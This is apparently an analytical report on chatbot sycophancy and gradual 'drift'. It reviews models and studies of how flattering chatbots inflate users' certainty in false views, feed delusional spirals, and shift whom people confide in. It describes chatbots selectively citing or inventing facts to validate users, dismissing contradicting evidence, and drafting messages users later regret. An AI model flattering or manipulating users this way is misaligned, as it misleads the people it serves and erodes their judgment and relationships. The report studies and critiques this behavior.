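A naive user assumes every reply is impartial. If that were so, a fact favoring the falsehood would turn up 3/5 of the time if the falsehood were true and 2/5 of the time otherwise, so each such reply multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A reply favoring the truth divides them by 1.5. If she gets twelve more replies favoring the falsehood than favoring the truth, her odds grow by a factor of about 130 (1.5^12), and her belief in the falsehood rises from 50% to just over 99%.

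A user who knows exactly how the bot chooses its replies would give them less weight. The table shows what happens after she voices the false view.

| Bot | Chance that it supports the false view | Naive user multiplies her odds by | User who knows the bot's rule multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Truthful but always selective | 64% | 1.5 | 1.31 |
| Always validating, invents facts if necessary | 100% | 1.5 | 1 |

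The truthful bot can support the false view unless both facts favor the truth, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so it finds support 64% of the time. If that view were true, the bot would find support 84% of the time. Support is therefore about 1.31 times as likely when the view is true as when it is false (0.84 ÷ 0.64). Support from a bot that invents facts is no evidence, because the bot would offer it whether or not the view was true.

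A user who understands the selective bot also learns a lot when it fails to validate her, because both facts must have counted against her view. She then divides her odds on the falsehood by 2.25. On average, she learns slightly faster from this bot than from an impartial one that reports a single fact at random. Selective facts do harm only if the listener doesn't know about the selection.

A calculation from the paper's values (not one that Chandra and colleagues report) gives the naive user a tipping point of about 71% confidence in the falsehood. With a truthful bot that always selects, her confidence tends to fall when it is below that point and rise when it is above. Three more misleading replies than helpful ones are enough to take her past it. In a conversation with no time limit, about 15% of such users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with about 0.8%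 of those who talked to an impartial bot.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. They used both kinds of sycophantic bot and two kinds of user. The informed user knows how the bot works but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate as equally likely and updates her estimate during the conversation.

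| User | Bot that invents facts | Truthful bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Catastrophic spirals become more common as π rises, reaching half of all conversations at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial bot for π from 0.1 to 0.5 | Fewer than for naive users, but more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.2 upward |

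Another test used a bot that invented facts at random instead of to please the user. It also caused spirals, but fewer among naive users, so the feedback between the user's opinions and the bot's replies causes some of the spirals.

The inventing bot became less dangerous to informed users above a flattery rate of about 0.6, because it flattered so constantly that they quickly noticed. The truthful bot was more effective against these users than the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fainter statistical traces than inventions do. This suggests that making chatbots more accurate would not by itself make their flattery easier to notice.

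They conclude that awareness campaigns would reduce spiraling but not eliminate it. That is correct within the model, but it gives little idea of how much risk remains for an informed user.

### A ceiling on the informed user's risk

The following check is this report's own. If a user starts at even odds and is correctly informed about how the bot behaves, her chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, however long the conversation lasts. This chance is averaged over the sycophancy rates she thinks possible.

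The reason is that correct updating keeps her average odds on a falsehood constant. Suppose she has just voiced the false view to the selective bot and knows its rule. With probability 0.64 her odds are multiplied by 0.84 ÷ 0.64, and with probability 0.36 they are multiplied by 0.16 ÷ 0.36. On average they are multiplied by

0.64 × (0.84 ÷ 0.64) + 0.36 × (0.16 ÷ 0.36) = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1

The naive user's average multiplier in the same situation is 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2, so her odds on the falsehood grow by 20% per round on average. The informed user's odds start at 1 and always average 1, even if each conversation stops as soon as her odds reach 99 to 1. At most 1 conversation in 99 can get that far, because any more would be enough on their own to push the average above 1.

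The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) explains it through a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets at fair odds and can't go into debt. No strategy gives the gambler more than a 1 in 99 chance of ever holding 99 dollars. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) applies the same bound to researchers who check their evidence after every observation and may stop whenever they like.

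The bound is an average over sycophancy rates, so an informed user's risk may be above 1 in 99 at some rates and below it at others. If she considers all rates equally likely, her risk can exceed 5% over at most about a fifth of the range. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, caution that such guarantees mean less when the starting assumptions don't reflect what someone believes.

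Even with an impartial bot, about 0.8% of users would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood if the conversation never ended, because facts sometimes mislead by chance. So sycophancy can add only about a quarter of a percentage point, on average, to the informed user's risk. With 10,000 simulations per rate, an increase of that size can easily be statistically significant. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases are sometimes small but point out that a small fraction of a billion users is still a lot of people.

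The ceiling rises for people who already lean toward the falsehood, to 4 in 99 for someone who starts out 80% convinced and 9 in 99 for someone 90% convinced. The ceiling protects users only against becoming confident in something false. An informed user who starts at 50% and talks to a bot that always invents facts will stay at 50% and learn nothing.

The paper's title therefore describes the naive user better than the informed one. The naive user is ideal only in that she calculates correctly, and she starts from a false picture of the bot. In the model, correcting that picture removes most of the danger, so there must be other reasons why warnings about flattery did so little for real people.

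One possible explanation is that the informed user in the model knows much more than any warning tells people. She knows the bot's exact rule for choosing replies and how strong each fact is, keeps a running estimate of how often the bot flatters her, and never mistakes a reworded point for new evidence. Someone who has only read that a chatbot "may" agree with them has none of these advantages.

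Real users may also choose poorly which answers to check. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as it was in the advertised tests. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best with a chatbot that exaggerates, because bold answers look well informed. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best when some answers lean toward what the user already thinks. The company gains nothing from agreement itself, but users check agreeable answers less. This suggests that users should check expected answers as often as surprising ones, although in the model the chatbot would then exaggerate instead of flattering them.

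### What an informed user passes on

In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model with 50-round conversations and counted only users who ended at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an inventing bot and a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5% of naive users became that sure. At every sycophancy rate, fewer than 0.2% of informed users did, which fits the ceiling of 1 in 99.

Konigsberg then had each user talk for ten rounds to a listener who had never used the bot. Compared with an impartial bot, a fully sycophantic one lowered the listener's average confidence in the truth by 11.4 percentage points when the user was naive and by 9.8 points when the user was informed. Konigsberg concludes that awareness protects users but hardly protects the people they talk to, because an informed user's remaining bias sounds moderate and listeners don't suspect it.

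The measure does not really support this. Many naive users become certain of the falsehood and others become certain of the truth, so they pull their listeners in both directions. Informed users who talk to a very unreliable bot mostly stay undecided, and their listeners learn little. Both groups lower their listeners' average confidence in the truth by about the same amount, but a listener who has learned nothing is much better off than one who is confidently wrong. When Konigsberg combined informed users with a truthful bot, the effect on listeners was too small to detect.

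### Certainty without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) reached a similar conclusion about naive users by a different argument. In their model, a user shares her best guess, and the chatbot responds with examples that would be typical if the guess were right. She takes these examples for independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief of a group of such users does not change, while each individual grows more certain.

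Suppose 100 users all think, on the same evidence, that one of two theories is 60% likely. After long conversations, about 60 will be almost sure of that theory and about 40 almost sure of the other, regardless of which is true. A survey of the group's average opinion would show no change.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule that produced them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Before the second and third guesses, GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot chose these sequences.

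| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Five times as many people found the rule when they saw random sequences, chosen without regard to their guesses. Like the truthful but selective bot of Chandra and colleagues, the confirming chatbot didn't have to invent anything, since 8-10-12 fits both "increases by 2" and the true rule.

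The evidence for lost discoveries is weaker than the evidence for inflated confidence. People whose guesses were contradicted were not significantly more likely to find the rule than people whose guesses were confirmed. The large fall in confidence after random sequences is a little hard to interpret, because nearly 30% of that group had found the right answer and 16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Batista and Griffiths also raise the possibility that the ordinary chatbot was responding to an apparent request for confirmation.

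A fifth chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, but none about which sequences to choose. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so praise reduced discovery no more than confirming examples did. PsyPost describes another experiment that tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts accounted for most of a sycophantic chatbot's effect on how extreme and certain people's attitudes became, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

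None of the puzzle solvers got a warning. The obvious next experiment is to tell some of them that the chatbot picks sequences to fit their guesses. They could then propose a guess they believed to be wrong and see which sequences the chatbot returned. This would test whether people can use the kind of knowledge that protects the ideal reasoner.

### Affection, fatigue and changing preferences

Unlike the ideal user, who wants only to know whether a claim is true, real users may want the chatbot's company or want the claim to be true. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who fell in love with a chatbot after it wrote love letters, and another who planned a wedding with one of its characters. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the researcher Jared Moore lists affectionate language among the hallmarks of delusional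 spirals, along with encouragement of grandeur and the user's mistaken belief that the AI is sentient. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such spirals and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of them.

A warning would have to persuade a user who feels affection for a chatbot to give something up. A user can discount the chatbot's claims about vaccines without losing anything she cares about, but if she discounts its declarations of love, she loses a relationship. The formula does not account for that loss.

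The model also leaves out fatigue. Its user reasons as well in the hundredth round as in the first, and 100 rounds is only 200 messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, with about 20,000 messages per person. After that many messages, a person is unlikely to be keeping careful track of which replies were informative.

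The model also omits the effect of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Its bot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so a user who begins to doubt her delusion will have her doubts validated, which gives her a way out. From those logs, Mehta and colleagues estimated that the strongest influence over time was the effect of chatbots' earlier delusional messages on their own later ones. The chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first than the users' influence on the chatbots but lasted longer. These statistical patterns come from the logs of people who mostly felt harmed, and they can't prove causation. But they fit a conversation in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* in which a user brought articles that contradicted the chatbot's claims to be sentient and the chatbot dismissed the articles.

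For drift, the most important thing the models leave out is preferences. Everything the informed user achieves depends on the question having a true answer, because the facts favor the truth slightly more often than the falsehood and she can learn to correct for the bot's selection. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI makes talking to other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Someone who comes to prefer a chatbot's company can do so without believing anything false. There is no correct level of enjoyment for her to learn, so there is no equivalent of the 1 in 99 ceiling for changes in what people want.

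## Slow change with no message to resist

Most defenses against influence need a target, such as an argument to refute, a trick to name, a motive to suspect or a fact to check, and drift may offer none of these. But small changes don't always add up to large ones. Researchers have recently begun to follow chatbot users for weeks instead of minutes, which provides some evidence on whether the changes accumulate.

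### What drift would have to be

To get past every defense that individuals have, drift would need three properties:

- **No single message.** The influence comes from hundreds of replies, none of which changes much or looks unusual. Inoculation and literacy courses mostly teach people to judge one item at a time.
- **No adversary.** Nobody wants the user to end up anywhere in particular, so a warning about somebody's motives would be false.
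- **No stable starting point.** Users' standards change along with their views, so when they look back, the change seems small or obviously right.

Drift rarely lacks a message, an adversary and a record of how things were before all at once. Nobody aims a flattering chatbot at a particular belief, but users can see its praise on the screen. The spread of "delve" involved no message and no adversary, but old podcast recordings still show how people used to talk. It is therefore more useful to ask which defenses fail against a given kind of drift than whether drift in general is irresistible.

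### How drift could happen

Repeated validation can change what people expect from each other. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people said they wanted understanding and validation much more from those close to them than from AI, but a sycophantic chatbot gave them more of both than a neutral one did. Even without any criticism of their friends, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led them to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (*d* = 0.18) and to feel less need to discuss the problem further (*d* = 0.26).

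Defaults and suggestions influence people because accepting them is convenient. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude who asked for ready-to-send romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Accepting one such message is a small decision, but accepting fifty may leave the user in a relationship that reflects the chatbot's idea of romance more than their own.

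People's style and opinions can also converge because millions of them consult the same few systems. The best evidence of convergence in style is the spread of words such as "delve", and the evidence for opinions is much weaker.

The last mechanism is feedback between what users reward and what models learn. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes this feedback on platforms that learn from clicks, likes and viewing time. The system's output affects what people click on, and those clicks become new training data, so small initial differences grow even though nobody intends this and the system is working as designed.

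This loop may change how chatbots talk more than the opinions they express. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined standard collections of human preferences that developers use to train models. The replies people preferred differed from those they rejected mostly in length, tone and style, and very little in the values they expressed. Training on such data is therefore unlikely to change a model's politics much, but it could still make the model more flattering, as OpenAI's withdrawn update showed.

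### When small changes add up

Whether repeated influence accumulates depends on how much of each change survives until the next one arrives. Suppose every week of use moves an opinion by an amount *a*, and a share *r* of any earlier change survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks, the total change is

total = *a* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is below 1, the total levels off at *a* ÷ (1 − *r*). The table uses an invented weekly change of 0.01 standard deviations.

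| Share surviving each week | After 8 weeks | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.52 | No limit |

The last three rows look almost the same after eight weeks. After a year, two of them show a substantial change of mind and the third shows a trivial one. A study of a few weeks can therefore rule out fast drift, but it provides little evidence about slow drift unless it also measures how quickly the changes fade.

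### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The most realistic test of slow influence so far is the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues. Their 3,160 participants, registered voters from three American states, first used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks to get comfortable with it. The chatbot then tried covertly to persuade one randomly chosen group for eight weeks, which moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote. One openly persuasive conversation moved a comparison group by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

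These results are evidence against strong, slow influence. The chatbot was instructed to pursue a target, and the researchers chose a topic on which they expected people to be easy to sway. Since the effect was still so small, it seems unlikely that undirected influence routinely transforms people's politics within two months.

But the participants got much less persuasion than "eight weeks" suggests. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. That averaged three conversations per person when it argued for the policy and fewer than two when it argued against it. Four in ten people never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

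People whose earlier chats offered more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered few, but their attitudes didn't shift more. The experiment was too small to tell whether the extra conversations had any added effect. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the two groups' attitude shifts would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

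There are better hints that the influence faded. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last day before the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week, and 0.034 overall. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose it after seeing the data and people with recent openings may differ in other ways. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. At that rate, if the same conversation were repeated every week, the total effect would level off at roughly six times the effect of a single conversation.

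However, persuasion doesn't always fade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions made people's moral judgments more lenient or stricter, and that the effects grew over at least two weeks.

The eight-week study can't settle the question of drift for other reasons. Its chatbot pushed against users' views, whereas flattery pushes users further in the direction they already lean. The study covered only one policy, while flattery or a distinctive style can appear in every reply on every topic. It also measured an opinion, and preferences may be easier to change.

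### Three weeks of flattery and a month of personal talk

Ibrahim and colleagues gave 1,364 Americans either no chatbot or one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Including a neutral chatbot makes it possible to separate the effect of validation from the effect of not being challenged.

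People who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to ask it for advice relative to friends and family than those who used the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19). They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. They were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral chatbot, and they didn't become less intellectually humble.

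Most of these effects don't seem to build up steadily. The shift in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and then persisted. People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster when the chatbot flattered them, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects would intensify or level off over months.

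In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether the chatbot had any information about them. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day.

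The clearest evidence of drift comes from a study in which nobody told the chatbot to flatter or persuade. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to have 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, randomly assigning them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants came to prefer AI over other people for discussing personal issues, but only when the conversations turned personal.

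The participants reported these preferences only at the start and the end, so the change may have happened in the first few days. Related experiments by the same team suggest that preferences can change quickly. After one five-minute chat about an emotional experience, 70% of people who talked to an AI system said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of people who talked to a stranger. Some of this difference is probably ordinary learning, because people found the AI system more supportive than they had expected.

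There is better evidence that chatbots change whom people want to talk to than that they gradually change what people believe. That is a problem for user training, which mostly addresses beliefs.

### What 1.5 million conversations can reveal

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom are from Anthropic, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. AI models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", so nobody had to read private chats.

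Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 cases daily. With moderate cases of any kind included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% for software development. These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

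In most conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, the problem got worse as the chat went on. Users asked for validation, got it and built on it. Conversations in which users handed moral judgments or decisions to the AI were usually more stable, and users kept returning for another verdict or script.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects drift in users, a change in the models, or a change in who rates conversations.

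Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had visibly adopted a false belief, which suggests they hadn't noticed. Ratings were below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Some of these users had sent messages the chatbot drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me."

Developers who train on such ratings could make the problem worse. To check this, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people would like and serves as a reward in training. When they picked the replies it scored highest, harmful ones became neither much more nor much less common.

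Sharma and colleagues couldn't measure drift directly because they analyzed each conversation separately, without tracking users from one to the next. They found clear signs that some users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions they regretted, but none that a user's values had changed. They warn against concluding much from the lack of such signs, since people may not realize for years that their values have changed.

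### Learning from one's own echo

Drift could also affect whole populations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge. In the paper's model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, each with random error. An AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to them. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier beliefs.

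Suppose there are *M* users. The AI system gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI system's answer a weight of λ₂. Every round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by

*M* × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while fresh evidence accumulates only steadily, so everyone becomes certain of a wrong answer that depends on early errors. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the result above 1. Larger populations don't necessarily cross this threshold, because people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group.

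The model supports individual defenses more than its conclusion suggests. Anyone who ignores the AI system and relies on her own measurements still reaches the truth. If enough people trusted the system slightly less, the multiplier could fall below 1 and everyone would benefit, including those whose trust hadn't changed. But the model assumes that people keep gathering their own evidence, and they may stop once asking a chatbot is easier.

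The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed nearly 840,000 conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. Among messages about morality, politics and religion, the range of ideas narrowed over a year for GPT-4 users but widened for GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

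Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which is fair. What people type into a chatbot isn't necessarily what they believe, and users may just have settled on a few uses for it. The researchers also cite laboratory experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which interaction between people and AI amplified bias, but they consider the tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, unrepresentative of ordinary use.

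### Can people be inoculated against drift?

The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. Inoculation teaches people to recognize a message or technique.
2. Drift contains no message or technique to recognize.
3. People defend themselves only when they think somebody is trying to influence them.
4. People can't detect the change by looking back, because their standards have changed too.
5. So inoculation can't protect people against drift.

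The description of inoculation is accurate enough. Drift in vocabulary offers people nothing to recognize, but they could learn to spot flattery. Spotting it may not help much, since the warnings about flattery barely changed people's conclusions. Komissarov, who wants to inoculate people against the patterns that Sharma and colleagues found, accepts that his lessons affect how people use AI more than how they relate to it emotionally.

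The weakest premise is that people need an adversary. They routinely check their weight and their bank balance without suspecting anyone, although a warning about motives probably works better when there is a motive.

The claim about changing standards matters most because it would undermine other individual defenses as well as inoculation. There are at least three replies to it.

People can keep dated notes on what they believe, how sure they are and whom they turn to for advice, so that they have a fixed record to check against later. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest a periodic review, for example once a week, to notice narrowing questions and growing certainty. People would have to compare themselves with the first entry, because comparing with the previous week would miss a slow change. They would also have to guess what to record, and few would think to include their favorite words.

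People can check an AI's advice against other sources. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much such outside information helps. Participants discussed five factual or reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Experience with the adviser didn't teach them whether to trust it unless they also learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

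That works for questions with correct answers. For preferences, the obvious outside source is a friend, and flattery from chatbots seems to make friends less appealing. Friends may also have changed through using the same chatbots, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out.

People can set rules in advance, such as waiting a day before any major decision or always asking one person who knows them well. They can also give the chatbot a standing instruction to argue the other side. Rules are the best of the three replies because they don't require anyone to recognize influence as it happens. However, a person who has slowly changed may no longer see the point of a rule they set months earlier.

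The argument therefore works against inoculation in the narrow sense, at least where drift involves no visible technique, but it doesn't show that individuals are defenseless. Its strength depends on how far people's standards change, and changing standards are a bigger problem for preferences than for beliefs.

### Agreeing to every step

Suppose a woman talks to her sister about everything that matters to her. In January she asks a chatbot to help word a difficult message to her sister. In March she begins talking problems through with it before calling, so that she won't ramble. By June she often skips the call because the problem already feels settled. In December she confides only in the chatbot, rarely speaks to her sister and is content. She approved of each step at the time, and nobody deceived her. But if someone had described this outcome to her in January, she would have been appalled.

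Inoculation can't help her, because she never encountered an argument against calling her sister. A record would show the change but wouldn't prove that it was bad. She might read her January note and conclude that she used to be needy. A rule to call every Sunday would have worked if she had kept it in June, when she had what seemed like a good reason to drop it.

She approved each step, but that doesn't mean she approved the whole change, because she compared June with May and never with January. The formal proposal in *Constructive Alignment* limits both the size of each step and the total change. The first limit would allow every one of these steps, but the second would eventually stop them.

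But a limit on the total would also stop some good changes. If her sister were cruel to her and the chatbot helped her realize it, the steps and the total change could be exactly the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite danger to drift, in which AI systems tie people to values they have outgrown. A user who treats her January note as binding would be tying herself to old values in the same way.

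Neither of her verdicts is enough to settle the matter. In January she didn't know what the chatbot would be like, and the change itself may have caused her approval in December. Sharma and colleagues judge such cases by whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgments and actions fit their own values. They don't treat deference or the loss of a skill as harmful in itself. Their test helps when someone has come to believe something false, but is less useful here because the dispute is about which values are hers.

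A better test is how she would react to a full account of what happened. Would she still be content if she learned that the chatbot had agreed with nearly everything she said, and that this was why it felt easier than her sister? The change was probably harmful if the explanation embarrasses her, and probably learning if she can say what she learned and would have wanted to learn it even from a less agreeable source. It also matters whether she can go back, since her sister may not be waiting. The test isn't conclusive, because she would judge the account by her present values, but it requires more than contentment.

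### No trial over months

No study appears to have tested whether a user-side defense protects people against drift over months. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present their routines as a research agenda. Ibrahim and colleagues call for tests of warnings and prompts to reflect, though they expect changes to the models to matter more. The long studies of chatbot use did not give participants a defense, and the studies of warnings about AI lasted one session. The Bihar course protected students for at least four months, but against false claims rather than drift.

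An obvious first trial would repeat the three-week flattery study over six months and give half of the participants a routine, such as comparing their answers each month with their first ones and discussing major decisions with a friend. If flattery's effect stayed near 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, by the usual formula, to detect a routine that halved it, and more to allow for dropouts. That would be expensive but feasible, since Velez and colleagues kept more than 2,500 people in their study for eight weeks.

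## Earlier tests on repetition, advertising and body ideals

People were influenced without feeling persuaded long before chatbots existed. They believe statements they have heard often, come to like brands that appear in films, and compare their bodies with the ones in magazines. Researchers have tested defenses against all three effects, in one case with follow-ups of up to four years. None of the experiments involved AI, but they give some idea of what training could do against drift.

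### When familiar statements seem true

People tend to find a statement truer if they have come across it before, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

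Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found the effect after a month. Changing the wording doesn't seem to prevent it, and neither does disagreeing with the claim. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, repetition made climate-skeptical claims more believable even to people who accept climate science. So a chatbot that keeps restating a user's opinion in different words could easily make it seem truer each time.

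Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, tested whether a warning helps. In one experiment, 282 people read 36 trivia claims, such as "Biking is the first event in a triathlon" (the first event is swimming). Twenty minutes later, they judged those claims along with 36 new ones. Half the claims were false, and the researchers varied whether and when they told people this.

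| When people learned that half the claims were false | Repeated claims judged true | New claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78% | 48% |
| Just before judging the claims | 80% | 46% |
| Before first reading the claims, and again before judging them | 65% | 53% |

Across three experiments, the effect of repetition was 1.42 standard deviations without a warning, 1.55 when the warning came only before the judgments, and 0.68 when it came before people first read the claims. In one of the experiments, the early warning still helped three to six days later.

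The warning didn't consistently make people better at telling true claims from false ones. That isn't a serious criticism here, because repetition is not evidence and people should discount it for true and false claims alike. People believed new claims about as often as before, so the warning didn't make them suspicious of everything. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) reports the same pattern.

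Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, however, found no reliable benefit from such warnings. The average effect was 0.34 in studies that warned people before they first read the statements and 0.44 in studies that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the studies also differed in other ways. For more than 40% of the results, the researchers also had to estimate statistically whether there had been a warning. The randomized experiments are better evidence that an early warning can work, but the meta-analysis is a reason to doubt that it usually works as well as it did in Jalbert and colleagues' research.

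Another approach is to explain the illusory truth effect and ask people to resist it. In the first experiment in *Unveiling the truth* (Nadarevic and Aßfalg, 2016), this made no significant difference. The second experiment added reminders and comprehension questions, and the effect shrank but did not disappear. Calio (2019), in *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion*, also offered cash prizes to the most accurate of 167 participants. The effect was 0.27 among those who received the explanation and 0.57 among the others. But the explanation brought no noticeable benefit for difficult false statements, where people most need help.

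So people can partly correct for an influence with no persuader behind it, which counts against the idea that an adversary is necessary. But they did so minutes after reading a precise description of the influence, in a test where they knew some statements were false.

A habit of judging whether statements are true may protect people better than a warning. Ye and colleagues found that the later effect of repetition was only 0.10 when participants judged each statement's truth as they first read it, compared with 0.47 when they just read. This habit would suit chatbot users because it doesn't require them to suspect anything. However, Jalbert and colleagues cite research suggesting that it may protect people only against false claims they know enough to reject. People who have already rated a statement may also just repeat their rating.

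Even a direct correction can wear off. Calio describes an experiment by Brown and Nix in which people learned that certain statements were false. They found those statements less believable than new false ones after a week, but more believable after a month, presumably because the statements still felt familiar but their memory of the correction had faded.

### When familiar things become likable

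Repetition also makes people like things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which this happened only when participants had consciously seen the things. But people can see something without realizing that seeing it has changed how much they like it. There is little direct evidence on whether people who know about the effect can correct for it.

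The illusory truth experiments suggest that users might be able to partly correct for the effects of repeated exposure, but preferences are harder to check than beliefs. Someone who has grown fond of a song after hearing it ten times hasn't made a mistake, and neither has a user who has grown used to a chatbot's tone and now finds her friends abrupt.

### Knowing what an advertisement is for

Advertising is a form of steering, but much of it feels like entertainment. According to Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009), most theories of children and advertising have assumed that knowledge works as a filter, so children who understand that an advertisement is meant to sell them something should be harder to influence.

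*Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues, 2011) found no convincing evidence that knowing about advertising protects children from its effects. Its explanation is that modern advertisements work mainly through feelings, so children watch them without thinking much and don't use what they know. According to CCAM's *Announcement dissertation defence Esther Rozendaal*, Rozendaal's dissertation similarly concluded that teaching children about advertising is not enough, because they also need help using that knowledge to defend themselves.

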